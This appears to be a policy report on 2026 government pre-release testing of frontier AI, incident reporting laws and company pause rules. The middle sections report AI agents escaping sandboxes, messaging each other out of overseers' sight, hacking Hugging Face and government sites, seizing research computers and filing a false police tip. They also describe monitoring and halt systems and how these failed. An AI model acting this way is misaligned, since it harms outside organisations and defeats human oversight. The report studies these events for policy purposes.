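Without AISI's findings on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the public would have known less about the limits of both companies' safeguards, because CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments of American models.

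The Mythos 5 finding concerns a different danger, that a model may exceed its instructions without anyone attacking it. In August, AISI testers caught both OpenAI and Anthropic agents doing this in the laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The last two results come from the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had its security design reviewed, and did not deliberately leave a way in, but both Astra models found a way in. In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could succeed against a well-defended target, and this test partly answers that question for later models. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking, so ordinary users would not get the same results.

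Tests like these are expensive. AISI warned in July that cheap ones can underestimate a model's abilities, because models often get further into a network when given more computing power (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). A government that has to hurry may therefore conclude that a model is safer than it is.

### The White House asks to go first

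Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September without first giving AISI access. The Next Web, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and wrote that it was working with the US government to add international partners as quickly as possible.

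AISI still had access to at least one American model. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same week (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

On 24 September, two days after Burnham met Trump at the United Nations, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and described it as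 existing policy for every new frontier model.

A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to questions. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites Politico, the companies did not object.

Mythos 5.1 is the only model to which AISI is known to have lacked access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI confirmed that it had withheld any of them.

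The request became public more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out, so it may not be why Anthropic held the model back, although some reports treat it as the reason. Officials may have asked privately before 1 September, or Anthropic may have been following an earlier arrangement, since it had promised in June to work with the government on how to release its models. In August, CNBC reported that the administration was already deciding who could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner programmes, though the White House called participation voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

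The official's claim of a standing policy is also hard to check. The administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, and AISI tested it too, so AISI may have received it second. If the policy was always for AISI to receive models second, AISI could accept that as long as the American review finished early enough to leave it some time for testing before launch.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had dropped its request and that developers could again give AISI their models before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). The report came 17 days after the request became public and 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and reports that it also covers Google DeepMind.

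AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that AISI is still working with OpenAI, because outsiders can't switch off a model's safeguards without the developer's help. But AISI did not disclose whether it had the model before the 17 November launch, and nobody has publicly confirmed that it ever received Mythos 5.1. The reversal restored developers' permission to share models, but they can still decline to share them.

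### Who should test first

The official's security argument has some merit. A model like Mythos can find flaws in the software that runs American government networks, and the fewer people who know about those flaws before someone repairs them, the better. Each new organisation with access increases the risk that a spy or a careless employee will leak what the model found.

However, a head start of a few weeks would not make American systems secure, given how slowly maintainers have fixed the flaws that Anthropic reported. Thirty days might be enough to examine a few critical networks, but AISI would have to wait months or years for the systems to be secure. The risk of a leak from AISI also looks small compared with the risk from the roughly 200 organisations using Mythos, especially if the developer keeps the model on its own computers and the testers only send it requests.

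Others defended the American position on grounds of national interest. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of testing institutes could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Kommersant reported that Trump had objected to "globalist" organisations interfering in the development of American models. The lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's rules on online speech, which have little bearing on AISI's ability to find jailbreaks.

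The main objection to withholding models from AISI is that the United States would lose expertise it doesn't have at home. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. When AISI finds a fault, American users benefit too, because the developer fixes the safeguards for everyone. CAISI's small staff is already stretched by the pace of launches, so it makes little sense to turn away a larger team that works for free.

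AISI would also have less time to test models before launch. If a developer gives a model to trusted partners two weeks before launch, after a 30-day American review, and AISI has to wait until then, it gets 14 days instead of 44. That is plenty of time to find a jailbreak that takes AISI a few hours, but it may be too short for the expensive tests of hacking skill that AISI recommends. If a developer has no partner stage, AISI might get no time before launch, and most of the autumn's launches had no announced partner stage.

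Britain also needs to know what upcoming models can do. Its banks and hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, and the NCSC can prepare them better if AISI has already measured a model's abilities. Chatham House argues that tight restrictions won't fully prevent valuable technology from spreading. If so, Britain would still face attackers with similar models, but would have less warning. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) concludes from the June export order that Britain should be wary of building foreign models into critical infrastructure when another government can withdraw them.

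Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, went further, arguing that governments should make independent testing compulsory because an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". A British law could require tests before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering that model to British customers.

### The EU's powers and its lack of early access

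Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing long in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. Officials then know that a model is coming, but not how dangerous it will be. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the systemic risks and protect the model from theft. It must keep technical documents on the model's design, training and testing, which the Commission's AI Office can request. The developer has separate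 duties for serious incidents.

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, turns these duties into specific documents. The most useful is a safety report on each model, covering its abilities, the tests, the remaining risks and the reasons for thinking them acceptable. The AI Office should have this report by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 working days later. That is three weeks, longer than the average gap between the three companies' launches in 2026, so the AI Office could receive the full report on one model after the next model was out.

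Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, interview a developer's staff and examine a model directly or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is one of the grounds for a fine. Neither CAISI nor AISI has comparable powers. But the Act doesn't require a licence or a waiting period before launch, so a developer that has sent its documents can release the model the same day.

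The AI Office is also short of people for this work. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, about as many as AISI. Many of them work on other things, such as research funding and helping European companies use AI, and only one of the office's units specialises in AI safety.

The Next Web reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks. It also cites a Bloomberg report that ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1. Testing began 93 days after Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to its partners and nine days after Mythos 5.1 replaced it. ENISA helps governments and companies defend their networks and does not enforce the AI Act. No public report describes the AI Office testing a Mythos-class model.

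One reason may be that the Commission's powers make developers more cautious. A developer gets a free test when AISI finds a jailbreak, but if the Commission finds it, the developer may have given evidence to the body that can fine it. A company would then prefer to give the Commission only what the law requires, and only when the law requires it. The EU could reduce this worry by having a separate team do the early testing and promising not to fine a company for faults it repairs before launch.

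The Act also applies only to models that reach the EU market, so a model supplied only to American organisations probably falls outside it. The Commission therefore has less power over the restricted versions with the fewest safeguards than over public models such as Fable 5.

### Testing in sequence or in parallel

Suppose the United States, Britain and the EU each wanted 30 days to review a new model. The reviews would take 90 days if done one after another, 30 if done at the same time, and something in between if they partly overlapped.

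| Arrangement | Days until all have finished | AISI starts on |
|---|---|---|
| US, then Britain, then the EU | 90 | day 31 |
| US, then Britain and the EU together | 60 | day 31 |
| US starts a week before the others | 37 | day 8 |
| all three together | 30 | day 1 |

A sequence of approvals this long could take longer than a model remains its developer's best, as could the 90-day window in the draft order that Trump rejected. At 30 models a year, about seven would be waiting for approval at any time, compared with two or three if the governments worked in parallel. Each government would do the same amount of work either way.

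The advantage of testing in sequence is that the developer can fix what the first government finds, and the second can check the fix and look for harder problems. But by the time the third government finishes, the first one's results describe a model that is two months out of date. Governments testing in parallel all see the same version, so they can compare results. They will find some of the same faults, which is useful because criminals will probably also find a jailbreak that three teams found separately. To limit the duplication, each government could take the lead on one danger, such as hacking or biological weapons.

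Parallel testing would require more engineers from the developer. OpenAI stationed engineers in Washington for GPT-5.6, and it would need enough of them to answer questions from London and Brussels in the same weeks. Three governments would also hold sensitive results at once, which renews the American concern about leaks. Giving the United States a one-week head start would partly address that concern, because American agencies would have time to look for flaws in their most important systems, and it would add only seven days to the total testing time.

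The American and British institutes, CAISI and AISI, already know how to work this way. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described working with them to strengthen the companies' safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. In July 2026, the two institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together within a week of its release. Adding the EU would be harder because the EU would have to decide whether ENISA or the AI Office should do the testing, and developers would want to know what the Commission could do with the results.

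## The 2026 agent break-ins: reporting and pausing after something goes wrong

Most government reviews in 2026 took place just before or after a model's release. They could not have prevented the year's worst safety incidents, which began while companies were training and testing models on their own computers. In July, OpenAI was testing agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, so officials had no release date around which to schedule a review. The outcome depended on how soon the company noticed, whom it told and how quickly it could stop the model.

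### What OpenAI knew, and when

The first signs came in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), when agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to message each other and then to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both late that month. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The team's leaders didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their importance. They repaired the service and let the hacking tests resume, and by 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again.

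The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents searched other companies' systems for the answers, and from 10 July they concentrated on Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some agents refused to take part, while others took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers.

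Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without naming a culprit. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led investigators to the agents, and the next day they linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, ten days after the main break-in by Tom's Hardware's count. The announcement came 56 days after the first unauthorised internet access and two days after the alert that led to the discovery. Most of the delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice the problem or understand the early signs. OpenAI later calculated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company's timeline gives no date for telling any government.

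Hugging Face defended itself with open-weight models, including the Chinese GLM-5.2. OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for verified defenders, only after the attack. According to OpenAI (2026), by 28 July it had also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and it was contacting the services' owners directly.

### The other incidents

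Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Within nine days Anthropic had found and disclosed three break-ins by Claude models. More cases from both companies followed.

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told those affected | When the public heard |
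|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | from 10 July | early signs in late May; cause found 20 July | 21 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics site | June | by September | September | September |
| Anthropic: three outside systems | before 30 July | 21–30 July | by 9 September | 30 July |
| Anthropic: a fourth outside system | January | August | by 9 September | 9 September |
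| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | July | about two months later | about two months later | October |
| OpenAI: training run reached the internet | 20 September | within 15 minutes | no break-in reported | about 26 September |

All four Anthropic break-ins happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was live. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case. It found that case in August, seven months after the event, and only because it was collecting transcripts that METR had requested. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

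The Philadelphia case was less serious but took as long to find as some of the break-ins. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders, according to *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The police's system marked it as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes this kind of behaviour without naming the organisations involved. Some of its other cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency, and it judged the real-world effects minimal.

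Australia also complained about the timing of OpenAI's notice. An OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a government site for Medicare statistics in June, and OpenAI told the authorities in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened individual patients' records. *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the timing and manner of the notice unacceptable. By then OpenAI had found about 24 cases of misbehaviour by its agents and contacted dozens of outside organisations, with months of review still ahead.

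Government testers had the same problem. On 4 August, Britain's AISI reported unauthorised actions by models during its own hacking tests. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* gives the total as 19 instances, involving Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the test in nine of 43 attempts, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, but has since stopped providing it by default in these tests. Government offices that test models without safeguards therefore need the same monitoring and emergency procedures as developers.

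These incidents may be a small part of the total. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log every case and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least check the company's own investigation.

### Who has to report, and to whom

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines the term narrowly. It covers deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it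 and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the last part of the definition. Lawyers could argue either way, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls but did so during a test of hacking skill. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public-records law, so outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

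New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The state modelled much of the final law on California's and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. From 2028, it will also require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could find incidents that a company missed or decided not to report.

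In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice sets a deadline for each kind of incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches, so it covers an incident like the Hugging Face attack much more clearly than SB 53 does.

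| Rule | Who must report | Who gets the report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | developers of models above a computing threshold | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to police or a safety agency, if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | large frontier developers | state oversight office | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | signatories whose models carry systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
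| OpenAI's own policy | OpenAI | the public | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases |

On 16 September, OpenAI announced its disclosure policy and reported six more incidents. Any employee can flag a case. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a small investigation within 12, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Complex cases involving other organisations go on a slower track, even though these are the cases people outside OpenAI most need to know about quickly. OpenAI can issue a notice before it finishes investigating, but the policy doesn't require it to.

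There is little public information about the staff who read these reports. California's emergency office mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and SB 53 does not require it to have a minimum number of AI specialists. The EU's AI Office has only one unit for AI safety. None of these laws provides for reports to go automatically to CAISI, whose staff could assess them.

### One incident under each rule

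Suppose a large American developer is testing an unreleased model on Monday 1 March 2027. At 9 am the developer gets an alert that the model may have broken into a company that runs appointment software for hospitals in New York, California and France. The hospitals lose their bookings for a day, but nobody is hurt. The developer confirms at 9 am on Wednesday that its model was responsible.

| Rule | Due if the clock starts with the alert | Due if it starts with confirmation |
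|---|---|---|
| New York: 72 hours | 4 March | 6 March |
| EU code: cyber breach | 6 March | 8 March |
| OpenAI-style policy: simple case | 9 March | 11 March |
| California: 15 days | 16 March | 18 March |
| OpenAI-style policy: small investigation | 17 March | 19 March |

The two-day difference between the columns matters most in New York, where it is almost as long as the 72-hour deadline. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law, that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company could delay its report by taking longer to decide.

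The developer might not have to file any of these reports. Unless the model had deceived its developer, the incident would probably fall outside California's definition because nobody was hurt, and outside New York's if officials read it the same way. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts such testing outside the EU's AI Act. If a patient died a week later because of a missed appointment, California's law would probably apply, but the developer would first have to learn of the death. None of the deadlines in the table is for telling the software company or the hospitals, which could use the warning immediately.

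Shorter deadlines would not have helped much in July either. Counting from the alert on 19 July, the deadline would have been 22 July in New York, 24 July in the EU and 3 August in California. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before all three. Deadlines that start at discovery don't cover the weeks before it. A rule could instead require the company to monitor certain kinds of test, or to investigate within a day or two whenever a model reaches the internet without permission. The second requirement would have applied to OpenAI in late May.

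Early reports will also be wrong about important details. The first accounts suggested that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, and METR's figure of about 700 agents came 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. A regulator that received only a 72-hour report would have badly underestimated the attack. The EU's code deals with this by requiring updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

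### OpenAI's pauses

After the July attack, OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then restarted them one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The same announcement introduced a rule for emergencies. If monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

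On 20 September, an agent in a supposedly offline training run reached an outside chatbot and asked it for help with a research question. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff were confused about whether to pause the run. Someone stopped it by hand after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run continued for about two hours too long. 罗 reports that OpenAI had also left this training environment out of a separate monitoring system that should have detected the unusual traffic.

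OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It did not resume training the model involved, and planned a new run with further changes.

OpenAI separately held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September, it said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes a model more useful in ordinary work, but it also led the July agents to break into other companies' systems when they couldn't solve their tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra model than OpenAI had planned.

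These pauses affected research more than sales. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, while it had paused training of its most capable models. That may have been reasonable, since the finished models had passed tests that a model in training had not. But a pause at a frontier company can leave its release schedule mostly intact.

Anthropic didn't pause. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, it had disclosed three break-ins by its models. Those cases involved a connection that Claude had been told didn't exist, so a better test setup might have prevented them without a halt in training. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding more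 unintended actions.

### The halt rules of November

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to make it behave. Frontier training now runs without internet access, and groups of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can fix the gaps the models find.

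The company also built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It works on the computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on whether individual researchers included a stop function in their programs. If Control Room fails, the frontier models stop too. This fixes one of September's two problems, but not the delay in giving the order, which took staff two and a half hours. OpenAI's solution to the delay is to stop a model automatically when monitoring detects that it has reached the internet, but an automatic stop failed in September. Regular drills would show whether it now works, and OpenAI could publish the results without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

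Most government plans leave out a risk that arises in the second stage, when employees start using a model for their work and it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore has to rely less on isolation and more on how the model behaves. The company monitors all use of frontier models at this stage, particularly for attempts to send confidential information outside.

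### What part officials had

No public account describes officials ordering or approving any of these pauses. OpenAI's August announcement presents the pause as the company's own decision. Officials had no obvious power to order one. Executive Order 14409 covers access before release, and SB 53 requires reports but gives California no power to halt training.

Political pressure was stronger by September. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives, including OpenAI president Greg Brockman, were due to meet President Trump at the White House. OpenAI's own tests gave it enough reason to hold the model back, though a fresh example of restraint would also have been useful at the meeting. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, the company was also unlikely to want to release a model with a known tendency to exceed its permissions.

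Officials had even less to do with the restarts. Beaumont reports that OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards. The company itself decided when it was confident enough. In September it proposed safety documents before further training, but didn't ask for officials to approve them. Anthropic had suffered in June because Commerce gave it no criteria for ending the Fable 5 order. During OpenAI's pauses, nobody outside the company could tell what it had to fix before it resumed. OpenAI could publish a short list of required fixes when it announces a pause and let METR or CAISI confirm each one before the restart.

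A joint pause by several companies would be harder. Sam Altman publicly backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development, and TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

### Lawsuits and investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the complaint, he argues that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its tests poorly and misled the public about its safety practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

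The suit relies on California's general unfair competition law and its public nuisance rules. Xinhua lists no separate claim under SB 53, which may reflect that law's narrow definition of an incident. The state wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation.

One allegation concerns disclosure. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of those incidents public. Some of the roughly 53 others may be minor or still under investigation. If each counted as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be about $265,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and orders to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

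The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic since the summer, using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, and it reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported. The Senate is also investigating the Hugging Face attack.

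The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. The Commission's fines depend on a company's turnover and could be far larger than the amount California is seeking per violation. The first question in the case may be whether the research exemption covers a test that breaks into a real company. If the exemption applies, the EU could regulate a model's release but not the kind of testing that caused the 2026 incidents.

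### Whether penalties bring out more information

Legal pressure produced more information from OpenAI than voluntary disclosure did. Investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public had. The threat of a case also didn't stop OpenAI from publishing. Bonta announced the investigation in September and sent a subpoena on September 30. OpenAI published incident reports that month and its new halt rules two days after the lawsuit.

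Legal action over misleading statements could discourage AI companies from writing openly about safety. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and the FTC is examining deceptive practices. In such cases, a company's own statements become evidence against it, so its lawyers have reason to cut a promise about monitoring from a safety document or replace a frank account of a failure with a few vague lines. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", which helps readers understand how serious it was but also helps a prosecutor. Companies that publish little would face less risk under these laws, even if their models behaved just as badly.

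Reporting laws, by contrast, penalise companies for failing to report. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation, and New York allows the same for a first offence. To encourage companies to report early signs, a state could widen its definition of an incident to include any unauthorised entry into someone else's systems. It could also reduce the fine for the underlying failure when a company reports it promptly, and keep the full penalty for companies that hide an incident or lie about it. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for shared protocols, so the company may accept a wider duty to report if its rivals face the same one.

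Confidential reports would encourage developers to be frank, but they can't replace public reports. Anthropic started looking for its own break-ins because OpenAI had published an account of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had sent that account only to an emergency office in California, Anthropic might not have searched its records that month, and the owners of the systems that Claude had entered would have waited longer to learn of the break-ins. A developer could tell the victim and the regulator within a day or two, then publish a version without the technical details once the victim has fixed the weakness.

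## Plans that companies and officials could agree in advance

In June 2026 Anthropic and the Commerce Department had to improvise contacts, tests and criteria while Fable 5 was offline. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed several ways to plan ahead. Some proposals set a response in advance for each dangerous ability a model might have, while others focus on what a government must be able to do in a crisis, whatever its cause.

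### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to respond in a particular way if tests show that a model has a particular ability. For example, OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for hacking each trigger a set of safeguards.

The condition that triggers a plan has to be something testers can measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes a test of whether a model helps people carry out a biological attack. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds. A developer could promise, for instance, not to release a model that doubles the novices' success rate until its safeguards bring the rate back down.

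Such promises don't require anyone to predict when a model will cross the line, which makes them useful in a field where forecasts disagree widely. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the idea was first meant for governments, but it was companies that adopted it. Before a model crosses the line, a government needs to know who will act and with what authority, money and expertise. In April, for example, it would have helped to have a rule giving CISA access to any model that can take over a company network by itself and requiring the agency to warn utilities within a week. CISA still had no access to Mythos Preview two weeks after its launch.

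Developers' published thresholds differ a good deal, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Companies can also rewrite their commitments when a rival gets ahead. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to harmonise, check and enforce these commitments.

### Early warning

A promised response helps little if the warning comes too late. OpenAI announced its early evidence about Astra's hacking ability 16 days before launching the model, about half the time a 30-day review would take.

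To give earlier notice, developers following the EU's code of practice define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest tier they have reached so far. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a US bill of 25 June that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities.

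Early estimates will often be wrong because nobody can fully test a model that is still in training. Officials can allow for this by responding to a weak warning with a small step, such as reserving testers for a certain month, and waiting for test results before they ask a company to hold anything back.

### China's emergency system

China already has a national system that could receive such warnings. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, monitoring for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to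 generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

Chinese companies must also register many public-facing models and pass a security assessment before launch, which no US federal law requires. But the assessment is mostly about content, such as whether a model's output upholds "core socialist values" and avoids discrimination, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking.

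Zhang and colleagues propose using developers' own safety policies to close this gap. In the prevention phase, a developer would state in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Regular tests would then serve as monitoring. The proposal would make both compulsory. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a template for such policies, a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines". Under the framework, developers add protection and oversight when a model nears a yellow line, and they must not release or further develop a model that crosses a red line.

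Through the link, a worrying test result would reach authorities who already have emergency powers and practised routines. In the United States, the same result might go to CAISI, which has no power to give orders. However, the Chinese system would depend on honest results from the companies, which are scarce so far. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but hasn't published the results. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, so the response phase couldn't include a recall, and most of the benefit would have to come from the first two phases.

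### Planning for many possible crises

If-then commitments cover only the dangers that someone thought to write down. For years, defence and homeland security planners have tried to avoid this problem with capability-based planning, in which they list many different crises and work out what the government would need to be able to do in each.

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19. The country's security risk assessment still leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, or with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. Many of the worst AI scenarios could fall outside those limits.

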